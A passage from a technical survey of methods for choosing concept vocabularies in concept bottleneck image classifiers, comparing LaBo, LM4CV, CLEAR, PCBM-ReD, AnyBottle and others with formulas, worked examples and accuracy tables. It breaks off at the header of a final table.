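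For the factuality score, the ten images were photographs of the phrase's class, to test whether the phrase is true of that class. For groundability, they were the images with the highest CLIP scores for the phrase, to test whether CLIP's interpretation of the phrase matches people's. Workers also saw two control images from other classes, and the researchers discarded most answers that included either one.

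| Average over 11 datasets | With LaBo's selection | With random selection |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 24.0% | 22.8% |
| Groundability | 14.1% | 22.5% |

With LaBo's selection, people agreed with fewer than two of CLIP's ten best matches for a typical phrase. With random selection, they agreed with clearly more, though still only about two in ten. On nine of the 11 datasets, groundability was lower with LaBo's selection than without it. The exceptions were ImageNet and HAM10000, a collection of skin-lesion images, where selection improved both scores.

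Groundability fell most on the human actions of UCF101, from 29.93% to 8.08%, and on CIFAR-10 it fell from 23.10% to 5.70%. Yang and colleagues suspect that the workers could not see CIFAR-10's tiny images properly, but that doesn't explain the drop on UCF101, or the one on CUB from 23.07% to 15.63%.

With all the training data, the selection raised these bottlenecks' accuracy by 0.65 points but lowered their groundability by 8.4 points, a poor tradeoff for anyone who wants to read the concepts. The objective does not prevent this because neither term measures whether CLIP finds the feature that a phrase names. D measures how unevenly CLIP scores a phrase, whatever the reason, and coverage measures how similar phrases are as text.

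### Filtering out phrases that describe nothing visible

Another weakness of coverage is that it represents the whole pool, including useless phrases. If a quarter of the phrases about a skin disease concern its treatment, a phrase about treatment covers many of the others and scores highly.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Bottleneck with Visual Concept Filtering for Explainable Medical Image Classification*, added a term to LaBo's objective to counter this. Their visual activation score V(c) is the standard deviation of a phrase's CLIP scores over a set of images. A phrase about something visible should score high on some images and low on others, while a phrase about treatment should score much the same on all of them. The new objective is

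F′(C_y) = F(C_y) + γ · Σ_{c ∈ C_y} V(c).

A standard deviation is never negative and the new term is a plain sum, so it fits into greedy selection without trouble.

D already penalises phrases that score the same everywhere, but it needs labelled images. With one per class, it has to judge every phrase from seven photographs in HAM10000, which has seven classes. V needs no labels and can use thousands of images. This fits the results on that dataset:

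| Training images per class | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaBo | 36.5% | 44.9% | 44.5% | 43.0% | 58.5% | 80.8% |
| LaBo with visual filter | 53.2% | 45.4% | 47.4% | 46.1% | 61.4% | 81.0% |

The gain of 16.7 points with one image per class is large, but the results vary too erratically to trust it. LaBo did worse with eight images per class than with two, and the filtered version did much worse with two than with one. When Kim and colleagues computed V on 10,000 ImageNet images instead of skin lesions, accuracy with eight images per class rose from 46.1% to 56.8%, although everyday photographs should be no better for judging phrases about moles. They report only one figure for each setting, so it is hard to separate the filter's effect from chance in the choice of training images.

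The example phrases are more convincing. Phrases such as "others may require medical or surgical treatment" had the lowest values of V, while "dark brown or black mole with irregular borders" had one of the highest. For one basal cell carcinoma, the most influential concept changed from "early detection and treatment of skin lesions can help prevent skin cancer" to "surrounded by red, inflamed skin", and the model's diagnosis became correct. Still, a phrase beginning "a type of skin cancer that typically appears as" remained among the top three concepts. The filter keeps this phrase because it mentions something visible, even though it comes close to stating the diagnosis.

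*Understanding Multimodal Deep Neural Networks* (2024) uses nearly the same measure for a different purpose, which is to reduce a vast concept library to a manageable list before a second stage makes the final choice. It keeps the concepts whose CLIP scores vary most across a dataset's images. In both methods, the scores for a phrase can vary widely without tracking what the phrase describes, so the groundability problem remains.

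### Judging phrases by what they add to the others

LaBo scores discriminability one phrase at a time, so two phrases that both separate tigers from lions each get full credit, even if no phrase in the set separates tigers from leopards. An earlier method, from *Automatic Discovery, Association Estimation and Learning of Semantic Attributes* (Al-Halah and Stiefelhagen, 2017), avoided this problem. It selected single words from encyclopedia articles about object categories.

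The method represents each category as a node in a network. The link between two categories gets stronger with each chosen word that is more important in one category's article than in the other's. Discrimination is the entropy rate of a random walk on this network, which measures how unpredictable the walk's next step is. The rate is high when the walk can move easily from any category to many others, so it favours vocabularies that separate all pairs of categories. LaBo, by contrast, favours low entropy in each phrase's scores rather than high entropy in the network as a whole.

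A separate diversity term groups the words by topic and adds up the square root of each topic's total word weight. Two words of weight 1 contribute √2 ≈ 1.41 if they share a topic and 2 if they don't, so synonyms add less to the total. The method also gives each word a penalty, which is higher for vague words such as "become" and "allow", and limits the total penalty of the chosen vocabulary. LaBo has no such penalty, though one would have helped with GPT-3's vaguer sentences.

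Al-Halah and Stiefelhagen solved the problem with lazy greedy selection, a faster version of the greedy algorithm. A word's gain can only shrink as the set grows, so its old gain is an upper limit on its current one. The algorithm updates the word with the highest old gain first. If that word's updated gain is still the highest, the algorithm selects it without updating the others.

Redundancy can also hide from a text comparison. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) gives the example of "has wings" and "flight capable", which use different words but tend to be true of the same birds. LaBo's coverage compares text embeddings, so it may see two separate topics here. The Matryoshka method instead measures redundancy from the data. At each step it picks the concept c with the highest value of

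I(c; y) − average of I(c; c′) over the concepts c′ already chosen.

I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The rule rewards concepts that are informative about the class y and subtracts the information they share with earlier picks. It ranks all the concepts once, before training starts, so that a bottleneck of any size can use the top of the list.

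### Guarantees about the concept set

The greedy guarantee is relative to the best possible score, so the chosen set can still be poor if even the best set is poor. *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Li and Huai, 2026) aims for an absolute standard by defining losses for discriminability, coverage and diversity, and letting the user set a limit for each.

The method starts with GPT-3's concepts for a class and runs an object detector on each training image. The detector draws a box around each concept it finds and gives it a confidence score. The method keeps concepts that score at least 1 − λ. A higher λ keeps more concepts and lowers all the losses. The goal is to find the smallest λ that brings the losses within their limits.

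For this they use conformal risk control, a statistical method that sets a threshold on held-out data. With n held-out images and a limit r on one of the losses, it takes the smallest λ for which

average loss on the held-out images ≤ r − (1 − r)/n.

The subtracted amount accounts for the sample's limited size. If r = 0.2 and n = 1,200, roughly a fifth of CUB's training images, the average must be at most 0.1993. Li and Huai repeat this for each loss and use the largest resulting threshold. If new images are exchangeable with the held-out ones, meaning that their order carries no information, the expected loss on a new image stays within the limit.

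The guarantee applies to the average over images, so the concept set for an individual image can still be poor. It also requires that keeping every detected concept would satisfy the limits. If no threshold satisfies them, the method sets λ to 1 and keeps every detected concept, and the guarantee no longer holds. The final vocabulary contains every concept kept in at least one training image, so the method does not limit its size to a fixed budget K.

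The experiments raise further doubts. Li and Huai report a discriminability loss of 0.68 on CIFAR-10, within their limit of 0.7, compared with 0.88 for LaBo and 0.99 for VLG-CBM. Their formula for this loss is

1 − (total similarity of the kept concepts) / (total similarity of all concepts of the other classes),

where each similarity is 1 plus a CLIP cosine. If all ten classes have pools of the same size and the cosines lie between 0 and 0.4, the fraction can't exceed 1.4/9 ≈ 0.16, and the loss can't fall below 0.84. On CUB, with 199 other classes, it couldn't fall below 0.99, yet they report meeting the limit there too. Either the pools differ enormously in size or the experiments used a different calculation.

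Another figure conflicts with its definition. "Concept compliance accuracy" counts an image only if the model classifies it correctly and the concept set meets all the limits, so it can't be higher than ordinary accuracy. Yet for LaBo on CUB, Li and Huai report a compliance accuracy of 0.69 with ten effective concepts and an ordinary accuracy of 63.4%. Their own model reached 75.5% accuracy on CUB, slightly above VLG-CBM's 74.4%, but they trained it with extra images into which they had pasted examples of rare concepts. The method is an interesting way to set standards for a concept set, but these results are weak evidence that it selects better concepts than LaBo.

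### Five selectors on a class tree

Wang and Paschke also compared LaBo's selection with alternatives inside their decision trees, which they call Concept Flow Models. To build a tree, they average the CLIP image embeddings of each class and repeatedly merge the most similar groups. They then prune the tree to a few branching points.

Each branching point has its own concepts, chosen from the pools of the classes below it. It also has its own weights, which turn the concept scores into a probability for each branch. The probability of a class is the product of the branch probabilities along the path to it, adjusted by a learned factor. For one bowling photograph, the model assigned 99.99% to the branch "Sports and Athletic Events" and then 99.91% to bowling, or 99.90% overall.

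Each class depends mainly on the concepts along its own path, so each decision involves fewer concepts. On CUB, with a budget of 400, the tree was about as accurate as LaBo but used an average of 109 effective concepts per class instead of 358. The explanations are still imperfect. One of the most active concepts for the bowling photograph was "colored cue ball markings", which belongs to billiards.

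At each branching point, Wang and Paschke compared these selectors:

| Selection method | CIFAR-10 | UCF101 | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 81.25% | 81.79% | 57.54% |
| Highest average similarity to the images | 83.79% | 80.85% | 52.08% |
| Most varied phrases | 79.31% | 77.51% | 61.63% |
| LaBo's submodular selection | 87.18% | 83.29% | 59.71% |
| Lasso | 92.26% | 85.44% | 65.79% |

LaBo's method beat random selection on all three datasets by between 1.5 and 5.9 points. Yang and colleagues found a smaller gain of 0.65 points with full training data, perhaps because each branching point has far fewer concepts than LaBo's 10,000. But on CUB, choosing for variety alone did better than LaBo's combination of discriminability and coverage. The variety-only selector uses a facility-location function, the same type as LaBo's coverage term, so adding discriminability made the selection worse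 there.

Lasso was the most accurate on every dataset, and beat LaBo's method by six points on CUB. It trains a linear classifier on the scores of all the candidate concepts, with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights that pushes many of them to zero. The selector then keeps the concepts with the largest total weight. A concept that duplicates another adds little to such a classifier, so lasso can detect redundancy in the image scores, including redundancy that comparing texts would miss. Wang and Paschke ran this test within their own architecture, and lasso is the selector they recommend, but its lead is large. That lead suggests that classification accuracy is a better guide to useful concepts than D and φ, which are only proxies for it.

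## Can a small concept set be learned from image labels?

In Wang and Paschke's test, lasso beat LaBo's selector by keeping the concepts that a trained classifier relied on most. Yan and colleagues had already based a selection method, LM4CV, on classification accuracy in 2023. It picks one set of K phrases for all classes, so K can be far smaller than the number of classes, whereas LaBo needs at least one phrase per class. They reported 60.27% accuracy on the 200 species of CUB with 32 phrases.

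Image labels can't directly guide the choice of phrases, because networks learn by making small changes to numbers, and no small change turns "black cap" into "yellow bill". LM4CV therefore uses the labels to learn K vectors that can point in any direction, then selects phrases whose embeddings are similar to those vectors.

### From free vectors to phrases

The method has five steps:

1. Ask GPT-3 for useful visual features of each class, pool the answers, and embed every phrase with CLIP.
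2. Create K free vectors E₁, …, E_K, each as long as a CLIP embedding. Train them together with a linear layer on the labelled images. For an image embedding x, the model computes the K dot products E_j · x, and the linear layer turns them into a total for each class.
3. During this training, penalise vectors that stray from the region where phrase embeddings lie.
4. Take the vectors in order and replace each one with the phrase that has the highest cosine similarity to it, skipping phrases that an earlier vector has taken.
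5. Score the images on the K phrases and retrain the linear layer, starting from its weights in step 2.

Steps 2 and 3 minimise

L = L_CE + λ Σ_j √((E_j − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (E_j − μ)).

L_CE is the cross-entropy loss, which is high when the model gives the true class a low probability. The square root is the Mahalanobis distance between a free vector and the pool, where μ is the average phrase embedding and S is the covariance matrix of the phrase embeddings. This distance is measured relative to how much the phrases vary in each direction. If they typically vary by 0.1 in one direction and 0.01 in another, a vector 0.05 from the average has a distance of 0.5 if it is offset in the first direction and 5 if it is offset in the second.

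The penalty is smallest at μ, the average of the pool, so it pulls every vector there rather than towards any actual phrase. Only the classification loss keeps the vectors apart, because K identical vectors would be useless for distinguishing birds.

### What the replacement loses

A phrase's embedding rarely points in exactly the same direction as its free vector. If their cosine similarity is 0.7, then 0.7² = 49% of the embedding's squared length lies along the vector. The other 51% measures something that training did not select.

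Retraining the linear layer recovers some of the lost accuracy, because the layer can combine phrases. As with random words, accuracy depends on the space that the K directions span together, but matching vectors to phrases one at a time ignores this. Suppose K = 2 and training finds the vectors u and v. The pair u + v and u − v would give exactly the same predictions with suitably adjusted weights, but their nearest phrases may be quite different. The classification loss is equal for both pairs, so without the penalty, the final phrases depend partly on the random initialization.

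LM4CV can choose near-duplicate phrases, though it can't choose the same phrase twice. Six of Yan and colleagues' 32 phrases for CUB mention a white throat, including "distinctive white throat" and "distinctive white throat patch".

The order of replacement matters when two vectors have the same nearest phrase. Here is an example with invented similarities:

| | Phrase p | Phrase q | Phrase r |
|---|---|---|---|
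| Vector 1 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.20 |
| Vector 2 | 0.79 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

Matching vector 1 first pairs it with p and vector 2 with r, for a total similarity of 1.30. Matching vector 2 first pairs it with p and vector 1 with q, for a total of 1.57. The order changes the concept set, even though the numbering of the vectors is arbitrary.

### Results with 8 to 32 concepts

Yan and colleagues compared LM4CV with four simpler selectors. Uniform sampling draws phrases at random from the pool. K-means groups the phrase embeddings into K clusters and takes the phrase nearest each cluster's centre. SVD (singular value decomposition) finds the K main directions of the phrase embeddings and takes the phrases most similar to them. The fourth takes the phrases with the highest average concept score over all images. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

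| Selector | CUB, K = 8 | 16 | 32 | CIFAR-100, K = 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest similarity | 4.73 | 9.72 | 18.00 | 26.75 | 45.61 | 62.79 |
| K-means | 16.83 | 21.02 | 32.76 | 25.39 | 45.26 | 64.41 |
| SVD | 6.52 | 20.02 | 35.83 | 29.06 | 50.00 | 64.99 |
| Uniform sampling | 7.02 | 25.98 | 40.58 | 28.07 | 47.14 | 64.34 |
| LM4CV | 31.67 | 48.55 | 60.27 | 34.77 | 52.24 | 66.30 |

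On CUB with 32 concepts, LM4CV beat uniform sampling by almost 20 points. On CIFAR-100, it beat uniform sampling by only two points and SVD by 1.3. CIFAR-100 has classes as different as whales and motorcycles, so 32 random phrases from its pool probably capture many useful differences. The phrases for CUB all describe birds, and most do little to distinguish one species from another. The phrases with the highest average score do even worse than random ones, as they did in LaBo's pools.

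None of the four simpler selectors uses the class labels, so the comparison shows that labels help, but not that optimizing free vectors is the best way to use them. A supervised selector such as lasso would have been a harder test.

CUB's own attributes also did worse than LM4CV's phrases. With all 312 attributes, the annotators' yes-or-no labels gave 47.38% accuracy, slightly below LM4CV with 16 phrases. CLIP scores for the same attributes gave 52.60%. Yes-or-no labels carry less detail than CLIP scores, but adjusting them for the annotators' confidence lowered accuracy to 43.37%.

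All these figures are for the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP, and accuracy depends heavily on the encoder. With 32 phrases on CUB, Yan and colleagues also got 74.99% using ViT-L/14 and 82.60% using a still larger open-source model. Accuracies from different papers are comparable only if the encoders match.

### LaBo with the same budget

LaBo normally uses 50 phrases per class, which would give it far more phrases than LM4CV. Yan and colleagues therefore limited LaBo to one or two phrases per class and gave LM4CV the same total. They then trained linear layers on both sets.

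| Dataset | K (one per class) | LaBo | LM4CV | K (two per class) | LaBo | LM4CV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 200 | 60.93% | 63.88% | 400 | 62.61% | 64.05% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 78.11% | 80.09% | 20 | 84.84% | 87.99% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 75.10% | 75.12% | 200 | 76.94% | 77.29% |
| Flower | 102 | 80.98% | 87.26% | 204 | 86.76% | 89.02% |
| Food-101 | 101 | 79.95% | 80.22% | 202 | 81.33% | 81.85% |
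| Oxford Pets | 37 | 76.91% | 83.15% | 74 | 84.33% | 85.91% |
| Stanford Cars | 196 | 72.33% | 74.57% | 392 | 74.39% | 75.56% |
| ImageNet animals | 397 | 74.88% | 75.69% | 794 | 75.49% | 75.83% |

LM4CV beat LaBo in all 16 comparisons, by an average of 2.6 points with one phrase per class and 1.4 with two. Several of the leads, such as 0.02 points on CIFAR-100, are too small to mean much alone. The CUB result is more striking, because LM4CV with 32 phrases came within 0.7 points of LaBo with 200. LaBo selects phrases class by class, so it can't take advantage of a phrase that helps separate many species at once.

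### The penalty and the pool

The Mahalanobis penalty does not always help. On CUB, it lowered accuracy slightly with 8 or 16 concepts but raised it by about four points with 32 or 64:

| Penalty | K = 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.67% | 48.55% | 55.88% | 60.73% |
| Mahalanobis | 30.76% | 47.87% | 60.27% | 64.25% |

Yan and colleagues included λ = 0 among the values they tried, and their published CUB results for 8 and 16 concepts come from these runs with no penalty. On CIFAR-100, however, the penalty helped the smaller sets most. It added 2.3 points with 8 concepts and 1.4 with 16, but made almost no difference with 32 or 64.

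The choice of pool also seemed to matter little when relevant phrases were still available. Replacing the phrases for CUB's species with phrases for all the ImageNet classes changed accuracy with 32 concepts from 60.27% to 60.41%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy went from 66.30% to 65.61%. The search can evidently find useful phrases among many irrelevant ones. The ImageNet pool still contained relevant phrases because ImageNet includes many birds and its classes generally cover those of CUB and CIFAR-100.

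Two other experiments by Yan and colleagues show that a poor concept pool does lower accuracy. In one, they used ChatGPT to list ten colours and 44 shapes of body parts, and combined these into 440 phrases such as "green webbed legs". With 32 of these phrases, accuracy on CUB was only 47.46%. In the other, they changed the question they asked GPT-3. With eight concepts, asking for "helpful" instead of "useful" features made little difference, but asking for "useless" ones lowered accuracy from 31.67% to 19.64%, and asking for random ones lowered it to 5.85%.

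### What the learned phrases look like

Some of the learned phrases for CUB are clear visual features, such as "yellow head" and "olive green back and wings". Others describe behaviour ("Heavy bill for crushing seeds") or name a bird ("Broad tail that is shorter than other pelican species"). The phrases for Stanford Cars are more worrying because seven of the eight name a make or model, including "S6 badge on the trunk lid" and "unique HUMMER H2 logo on front grille". A badge is visible, but it reveals the class, much like the class names that LaBo filters out. Selecting for classification accuracy favours such phrases, so the pool needs filtering before selection.

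Yan and colleagues tested whether people preferred the learned phrases by showing Mechanical Turk workers CIFAR-10 images with two sets of four phrases, one learned and one drawn at random. Five workers judged each of 100 such pairs. They rated the learned set more useful for classification in 31.6% of answers and the random set in 19.0%, and saw no difference in the other 49.4%.

A short list of concepts makes it easier to correct a prediction by hand. In one example, changing a single concept score by 0.03 turned a wrong prediction of mangrove cuckoo into the correct yellow-billed cuckoo. But the concept was the phrase "White neck with a black collar and chestnut red head and breast", which describes neither bird. With 32 phrases for 200 species, many species have no phrase for what sets them apart, so their predictions rely on descriptions of other birds.

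### CLEAR: a larger pool and better matching

Dikter, Blau and Baskin (2024) similarly object in *Conceptual Learning via Embedding Approximations for Reinforcing Interpretability and Transparency* that LM4CV's small concept set can't represent the images comprehensively. They also criticise the greedy matching and argue that estimating the distribution of phrase embeddings takes a large pool, even if the final set is small.

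LM4CV's pool for Flower, a dataset of 102 kinds of flower, had only 503 phrases, while each embedding has 512 numbers. The Mahalanobis distance requires the inverse of the embeddings' covariance matrix, which doesn't exist when there are fewer embeddings than dimensions. Software can get around this, for instance by adding a little variance in every direction, but the pool still provides no information about the directions in which its embeddings don't vary.

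Their method, CLEAR, also trains free vectors and replaces them with phrases, but it draws on LaBo's much larger pools and uses a different penalty. A small network first learns s(x), the gradient of log p(x), where p(x) is the density of image and phrase embeddings around x. The gradient points towards places where embeddings are more common. Using it avoids computing the constant that makes a density add up to 1.

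CLEAR then copies each free vector and moves the copy several times by the rule

x ← x + (ε/2) s(x) + √ε z,

where ε sets the step size and z is random noise. This procedure is called Langevin sampling. The penalty is the squared distance between the vector and the final position of its copy, averaged over the K vectors. Training minimises the classification loss plus λ times this penalty. The Mahalanobis penalty has a single centre, but this one can pull different vectors towards different clusters. A dense region may still contain no suitable phrase, because the density covers images as well as text.

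CLEAR matches vectors with phrases using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the assignment with the highest total similarity. In the three-phrase example above, it would choose p and q regardless of the order. The algorithm is slow on large pools, so CLEAR first narrows the pool to the phrases most similar to each vector.

With 32 concepts, CLEAR reached 65.42% on CUB, compared with LM4CV's 60.27%, and 87.11% on Flower, compared with 80.88%. On CIFAR-100, it was ahead by less than a point at each of the three budgets tested. Dikter and colleagues also tested the parts of their method separately:

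- **Pool:** With LM4CV's 503 phrases for Flower, CLEAR's accuracy at 32 concepts was 80.09%, slightly below LM4CV's own result. With 5,100 phrases it was 87.25%. The larger pool therefore accounts for the whole gain in this case.
- **Penalty:** On Food-101 with eight concepts, CLEAR's penalty gave 39.10%, no penalty 35.09% and the Mahalanobis penalty 33.46%. The Mahalanobis penalty did worse than none at seven of the eight budgets.
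- **Matching:** On Flower, the Hungarian algorithm and nearest-neighbour matching tied with 8 and 16 concepts. At larger budgets, the Hungarian algorithm was ahead by at most 0.7 points.

Greedy matching is thus a flaw in principle but does little harm in practice, at least on Flower. The pool result also limits what can be concluded from LM4CV's ImageNet experiment, because a larger pool can help a great deal when the original one is small.

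### Learning a mask over single words

*Understanding Multimodal Deep Neural Networks* avoids the replacement step by training importance values for actual concepts. Its Concept Selection Model starts from 13,933 nouns and adjectives that people used to describe everyday photographs. Training on all of them at once could lead to a poor solution, so the first stage reduces them to 1,000 using the label-free filter, which favours words whose scores vary widely.

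The filter picks one word at a time. After each pick, it replaces every image embedding v with

v − (v · w)w,

where w is the chosen word's embedding, scaled to length 1. This removes the part of the image that the word already accounts for. After "dog" enters the set, "puppy" varies much less and is unlikely to follow.

The second stage does use labels. It gives each of the 1,000 words a number m, converts m into an importance between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function σ(m), and multiplies the word's concept score by that importance. It trains these numbers together with a linear layer to minimise the classification loss plus a penalty on the layer's complexity. Without the penalty, the layer could cancel out a low importance with a large weight. Finally, the method keeps the words with the highest importance and trains a new linear layer on them alone.

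With two words per class and the ViT-L/14 encoder, the Concept Selection Model averaged 84.26% accuracy over seven datasets, compared with 71.91% for random words and 87.18% for a linear probe. The gap to the probe was largest on a dataset of hairstyles, where the model reached 40.80% and the probe 51.76%. The study did not compare the method with LM4CV.

A user study with 20 participants tested the two stages separately. Participants saw an image with four words and picked the most prominent one. With the full method, 69.5% of their choices matched the word the model had scored highly, compared with 63.0% without the second stage and 51.5% without the first. In another task, they looked at a misclassified image and picked the concept most likely to be wrong, and the researchers set its score to zero. This corrected 33.0% of the predictions with the full method, 26.0% without the first stage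 and 21.5% without the second. The first stage, which selects words by their variation, seems to matter more for matching what people see, and the second, which selects them by labels, for correcting mistakes.

The selected words have the same problem as the car badges. The five selected words that vary most on CIFAR-10 include "frog" and "airplane", which are class names in that dataset.

### Learning which weights to drop

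*Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (Du, Dou and colleagues, 2025) learns a sparse selection of concepts for each class instead of one short list for all classes. A hypernetwork, which is a network that produces another model's weights, takes a concept's text embedding and outputs that concept's weight for every class. Because its input is a text embedding, it can also produce weights for phrases that weren't in the training pool.

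A function called sparsemax then sets most of the weights for each class to zero. For the weights s₁, s₂, … of one class, it computes

max(sᵢ − ξ, 0),

and chooses the threshold ξ so that the results add up to a number τ, the temperature. If the weights are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 and τ = 1, the threshold is 0.3 and the new weights are 0.6, 0.4 and 0. If τ = 0.1, the threshold rises to 0.8 and only the first concept survives. A lower temperature therefore leaves fewer concepts, although the paper's text describes the effect the other way round. Training minimises the classification loss over the hypernetwork and τ together, after a first phase that lowers τ until the model reaches the desired sparsity.

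Du and colleagues aimed for about 30 effective concepts per class. On CUB with ViT-L/14, their model reached 80.52%, compared with 68.15% for a version that simply kept the 30 most effective concepts. Learning the selection gained 12 points on CUB but made almost no difference on CIFAR-10. A dense linear model reached 85.22% on CUB.

These results don't show that a small vocabulary is enough, because 30 is the number of concepts per class, not the total. LM4CV uses 32 phrases in total for CUB.

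They also replaced the whole pool with new phrases from the language models DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, without further training. Accuracy on CUB fell from 80.52% to 23.06% and 28.69%, respectively, but stayed above 94% on CIFAR-10. In one case, the model misclassified an indigo bunting, a bright blue bird, because DeepSeek-V3's phrases didn't include the colour blue. LM4CV's accuracy barely changed with the ImageNet pool, but it had repeated its search and retrained the linear layer on the new phrases. The hypernetwork had to predict the new phrases' weights from the text alone, which is much harder when the classes differ only in small details.

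## Can concepts be added one at a time, according to what the current set misses?

LM4CV learns its K vectors together, so a user who wants a larger or smaller set has to rerun the search. Matching pursuit, a technique from signal processing, builds the set one concept at a time, each time adding the concept that best explains what the current set leaves unexplained.

LaBo also picks phrases one at a time, but its coverage term only compares phrases with other phrases. Matching pursuit needs a target, a list of numbers that the chosen concepts should reproduce. PCBM-ReD, a recent method, uses the image embeddings as its target, while AnyBottle uses another classifier's predictions.

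### One round of matching pursuit

Suppose a good classifier gives "Arctic tern" totals of 3, 2, 1 and 0 on four photographs, and we want to reproduce these totals from a few concepts. The scores below are invented. We measure the match between a concept's scores c and the target totals y by |c · y| / ‖c‖, which is large when the two lists rise and fall together.

| Concept | Scores on the four photographs | Match with target | Match with residual |
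|---|---|---|---|
| "black cap" | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 3.54 | chosen |
| "dark crown" | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 2.89 | 0 |
| "forked tail" | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 2.83 | 1.06 |

1. "Black cap" has the best match, so it enters the set.
2. The best weight for it is 2.5, which gives totals of 2.5, 2.5, 0 and 0.
3. Subtracting these from the target leaves the residual: 0.5, −0.5, 1 and 0.
4. "Forked tail" has the best match with the residual, so it enters next.

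Ranking the concepts separately would have put "dark crown" second, although it explains nothing that "black cap" has missed.

The most common version, orthogonal matching pursuit, now refits all the weights. The new weights, 2 for the cap and 1 for the tail, give totals of exactly 3, 2, 1 and 0. Without refitting, the cap would keep its weight of 2.5 and an error would remain.

The procedure never removes a concept, even if later choices make it unnecessary. It can also miss two concepts that are useful only as a pair, because it tests them one at a time.

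### Rebuilding the image embeddings

Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026), in *Concepts from Representations*, use image embeddings as the target. Their method, PCBM-ReD, looks for a set of phrases whose text embeddings can be added up, with suitable weights, to rebuild the embedding of each training image. If I_i is the embedding of image i and t_c is the embedding of phrase c, the method seeks the set C that minimises

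Σ_i min_β ‖I_i − Σ_{c ∈ C} β_c t_c‖².

The weights β can differ between images, but the phrases are the same for all images. The formula contains no class labels.

At each step, the method adds the phrase that leaves the smallest total error after refitting. This is equivalent to taking each candidate's embedding t, removing the part that the chosen phrases can already build, and calling the remainder r. The error then falls by

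Σ_i (r · I_i)² / ‖r‖²,

and the phrase with the largest reduction wins. The published pseudocode maximises the error in the first step, but this looks like a misprint, because the derivation minimises it throughout.

Selection stops when the set reaches a preset size or when every remaining phrase has r = 0, meaning each is an exact linear combination of the chosen phrases. In a 768-dimensional space, the second condition is met after at most 768 phrases.

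The rule guarantees that no chosen phrase is a weighted sum of the others, but it only weakly guards against near-duplicates. If "white throat" is in the set and "white throat patch" has a similarity of 0.95 to it, the remainder r holds about a tenth of the second phrase's squared length. Dividing by ‖r‖² scales this remainder up to full size, so the phrase can still be chosen if images vary a lot in that direction. A user would then see a name that mostly describes what "white throat" already covers. Ordinary matching pursuit divides by the length of the whole phrase embedding, which makes near-duplicates less likely to be chosen.

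Gong and colleagues compared their selector with random sampling and k-means clustering, averaging accuracy over CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CUB. Their selector was more accurate at every set size they tested. Its lead was clearest for small sets, and its accuracy nearly levelled off at 300 concepts. The comparison is fair because neither baseline uses labels, but it doesn't show whether selecting concepts by rebuilding embeddings works better than using a supervised selector such as lasso.

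A concept that helps to rebuild an image's embedding may not help to classify the image. The embedding also describes the background, lighting and pose, so a phrase about green leaves might help to rebuild the embeddings of many bird photographs without identifying any species. PCBM-ReD relies on filtering its candidate concepts to prevent this. A language model rates each candidate from 1 to 10, with instructions to avoid features such as unrelated backgrounds, and the method keeps those that score above 6.

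The full system averaged 86.97% over 11 datasets, compared with 85.72% for LaBo and 87.38% for a linear probe. We can learn little from these figures about the choice of phrases, because PCBM-ReD replaces ordinary concept scores with weights from a second run of orthogonal matching pursuit, done separately on each image. The implementation searches over the number of phrases per image, starting at 650. With that many phrases, almost any independent vocabulary could rebuild most of a 768-number image embedding.

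PCBM-ReD chooses its vocabulary without using labels, which is useful when labels are scarce. With 1 to 16 labelled images per class, it beat LaBo by five points on average, though it used all the training images, without their labels, to choose the vocabulary.

### Rebuilding a teacher's predictions

AnyBottle (Stammer et al., October 2026) first trains a "teacher", a small neural network without concepts, to classify the image embeddings. It then searches for concepts that can reproduce the teacher's scores for each class. Because the teacher is trained on labels, its scores reflect only what it has learned about telling the classes apart.

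AnyBottle takes its candidate concepts from a sparse autoencoder rather than a language model. A sparse autoencoder is a network that turns an embedding into a long list of numbers, almost all of them zero, and then rebuilds the embedding from the nonzero ones. Because only a few numbers can be nonzero at once, each tends to represent a recurring pattern, such as a type of ear. AnyBottle's autoencoder has 8,192 of these patterns and uses 12 for each small patch of an image. A concept's score for an image is its highest value on any patch.

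At this stage the concepts have no names. After selection, a software agent proposes names by testing what each concept responds to, for example on edited images. This is practical for a few dozen concepts but would not be for all 8,192 candidates. The names can still be wrong. The agent named one concept "gas-station fuel nozzle / car fuel-filler inlet", although several of the images that activated it probably showed chainsaw handles.

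Each round of selection has five steps:

1. Fit the teacher's class scores as weighted sums of the chosen concepts' activations, plus a constant. The residual R is the table of remaining errors, with a row for each image and a column for each class.
2. Take the images with the largest errors and look for blind spots. These are patches that strongly influence the teacher's score for the true class but not the bottleneck's.
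3. Make a shortlist of concepts that are active in the blind spots. Drop those that appear in too few images, and rank the rest by δ log(1 + n), where δ is a concept's average strength and n is the number of images in which it appears.
4. Compute ‖c_jᵀR‖ / ‖c_j‖ for each concept on the shortlist, where c_j lists its activations on all images. Add the concept with the highest value.
5. Retrain the bottleneck's linear layer and start again.

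The ranking in step 3 favours patterns that explain many failures. A concept with strength 2 in three images scores 2.8, while one with strength 1.5 in 20 images scores 4.6. The formula in step 4 combines the match from the tern example over all classes.

The constant in step 1 keeps a concept from scoring well just because it is active on every image. PCBM-ReD's formula has no constant, so the first concepts selected may be phrases that fit the average image.

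AnyBottle stops selecting concepts when no suitable candidate is left, the bottleneck's accuracy is close enough to the teacher's, several rounds pass without improvement, or it reaches a limit on rounds. It then goes back to the set of concepts it had in the round with the best accuracy on held-out images.

On Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, the eleventh round added a toothed-chain concept that improved recognition of chainsaws. The fifteenth added a concept for small spheres, which helped with golf balls. For tasks with many classes, AnyBottle can start with one concept per class and use the residual only after that, as it did on four of the six vision datasets.

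### How many concepts AnyBottle needs

Stammer and colleagues compared the full method with one that adds random concepts from the same autoencoder. The gap is the bottleneck's accuracy minus the teacher's, in percentage points, with all classes weighted equally. All figures are averages over three runs.

| Dataset | Concepts, AnyBottle | Gap | Concepts, random selection | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
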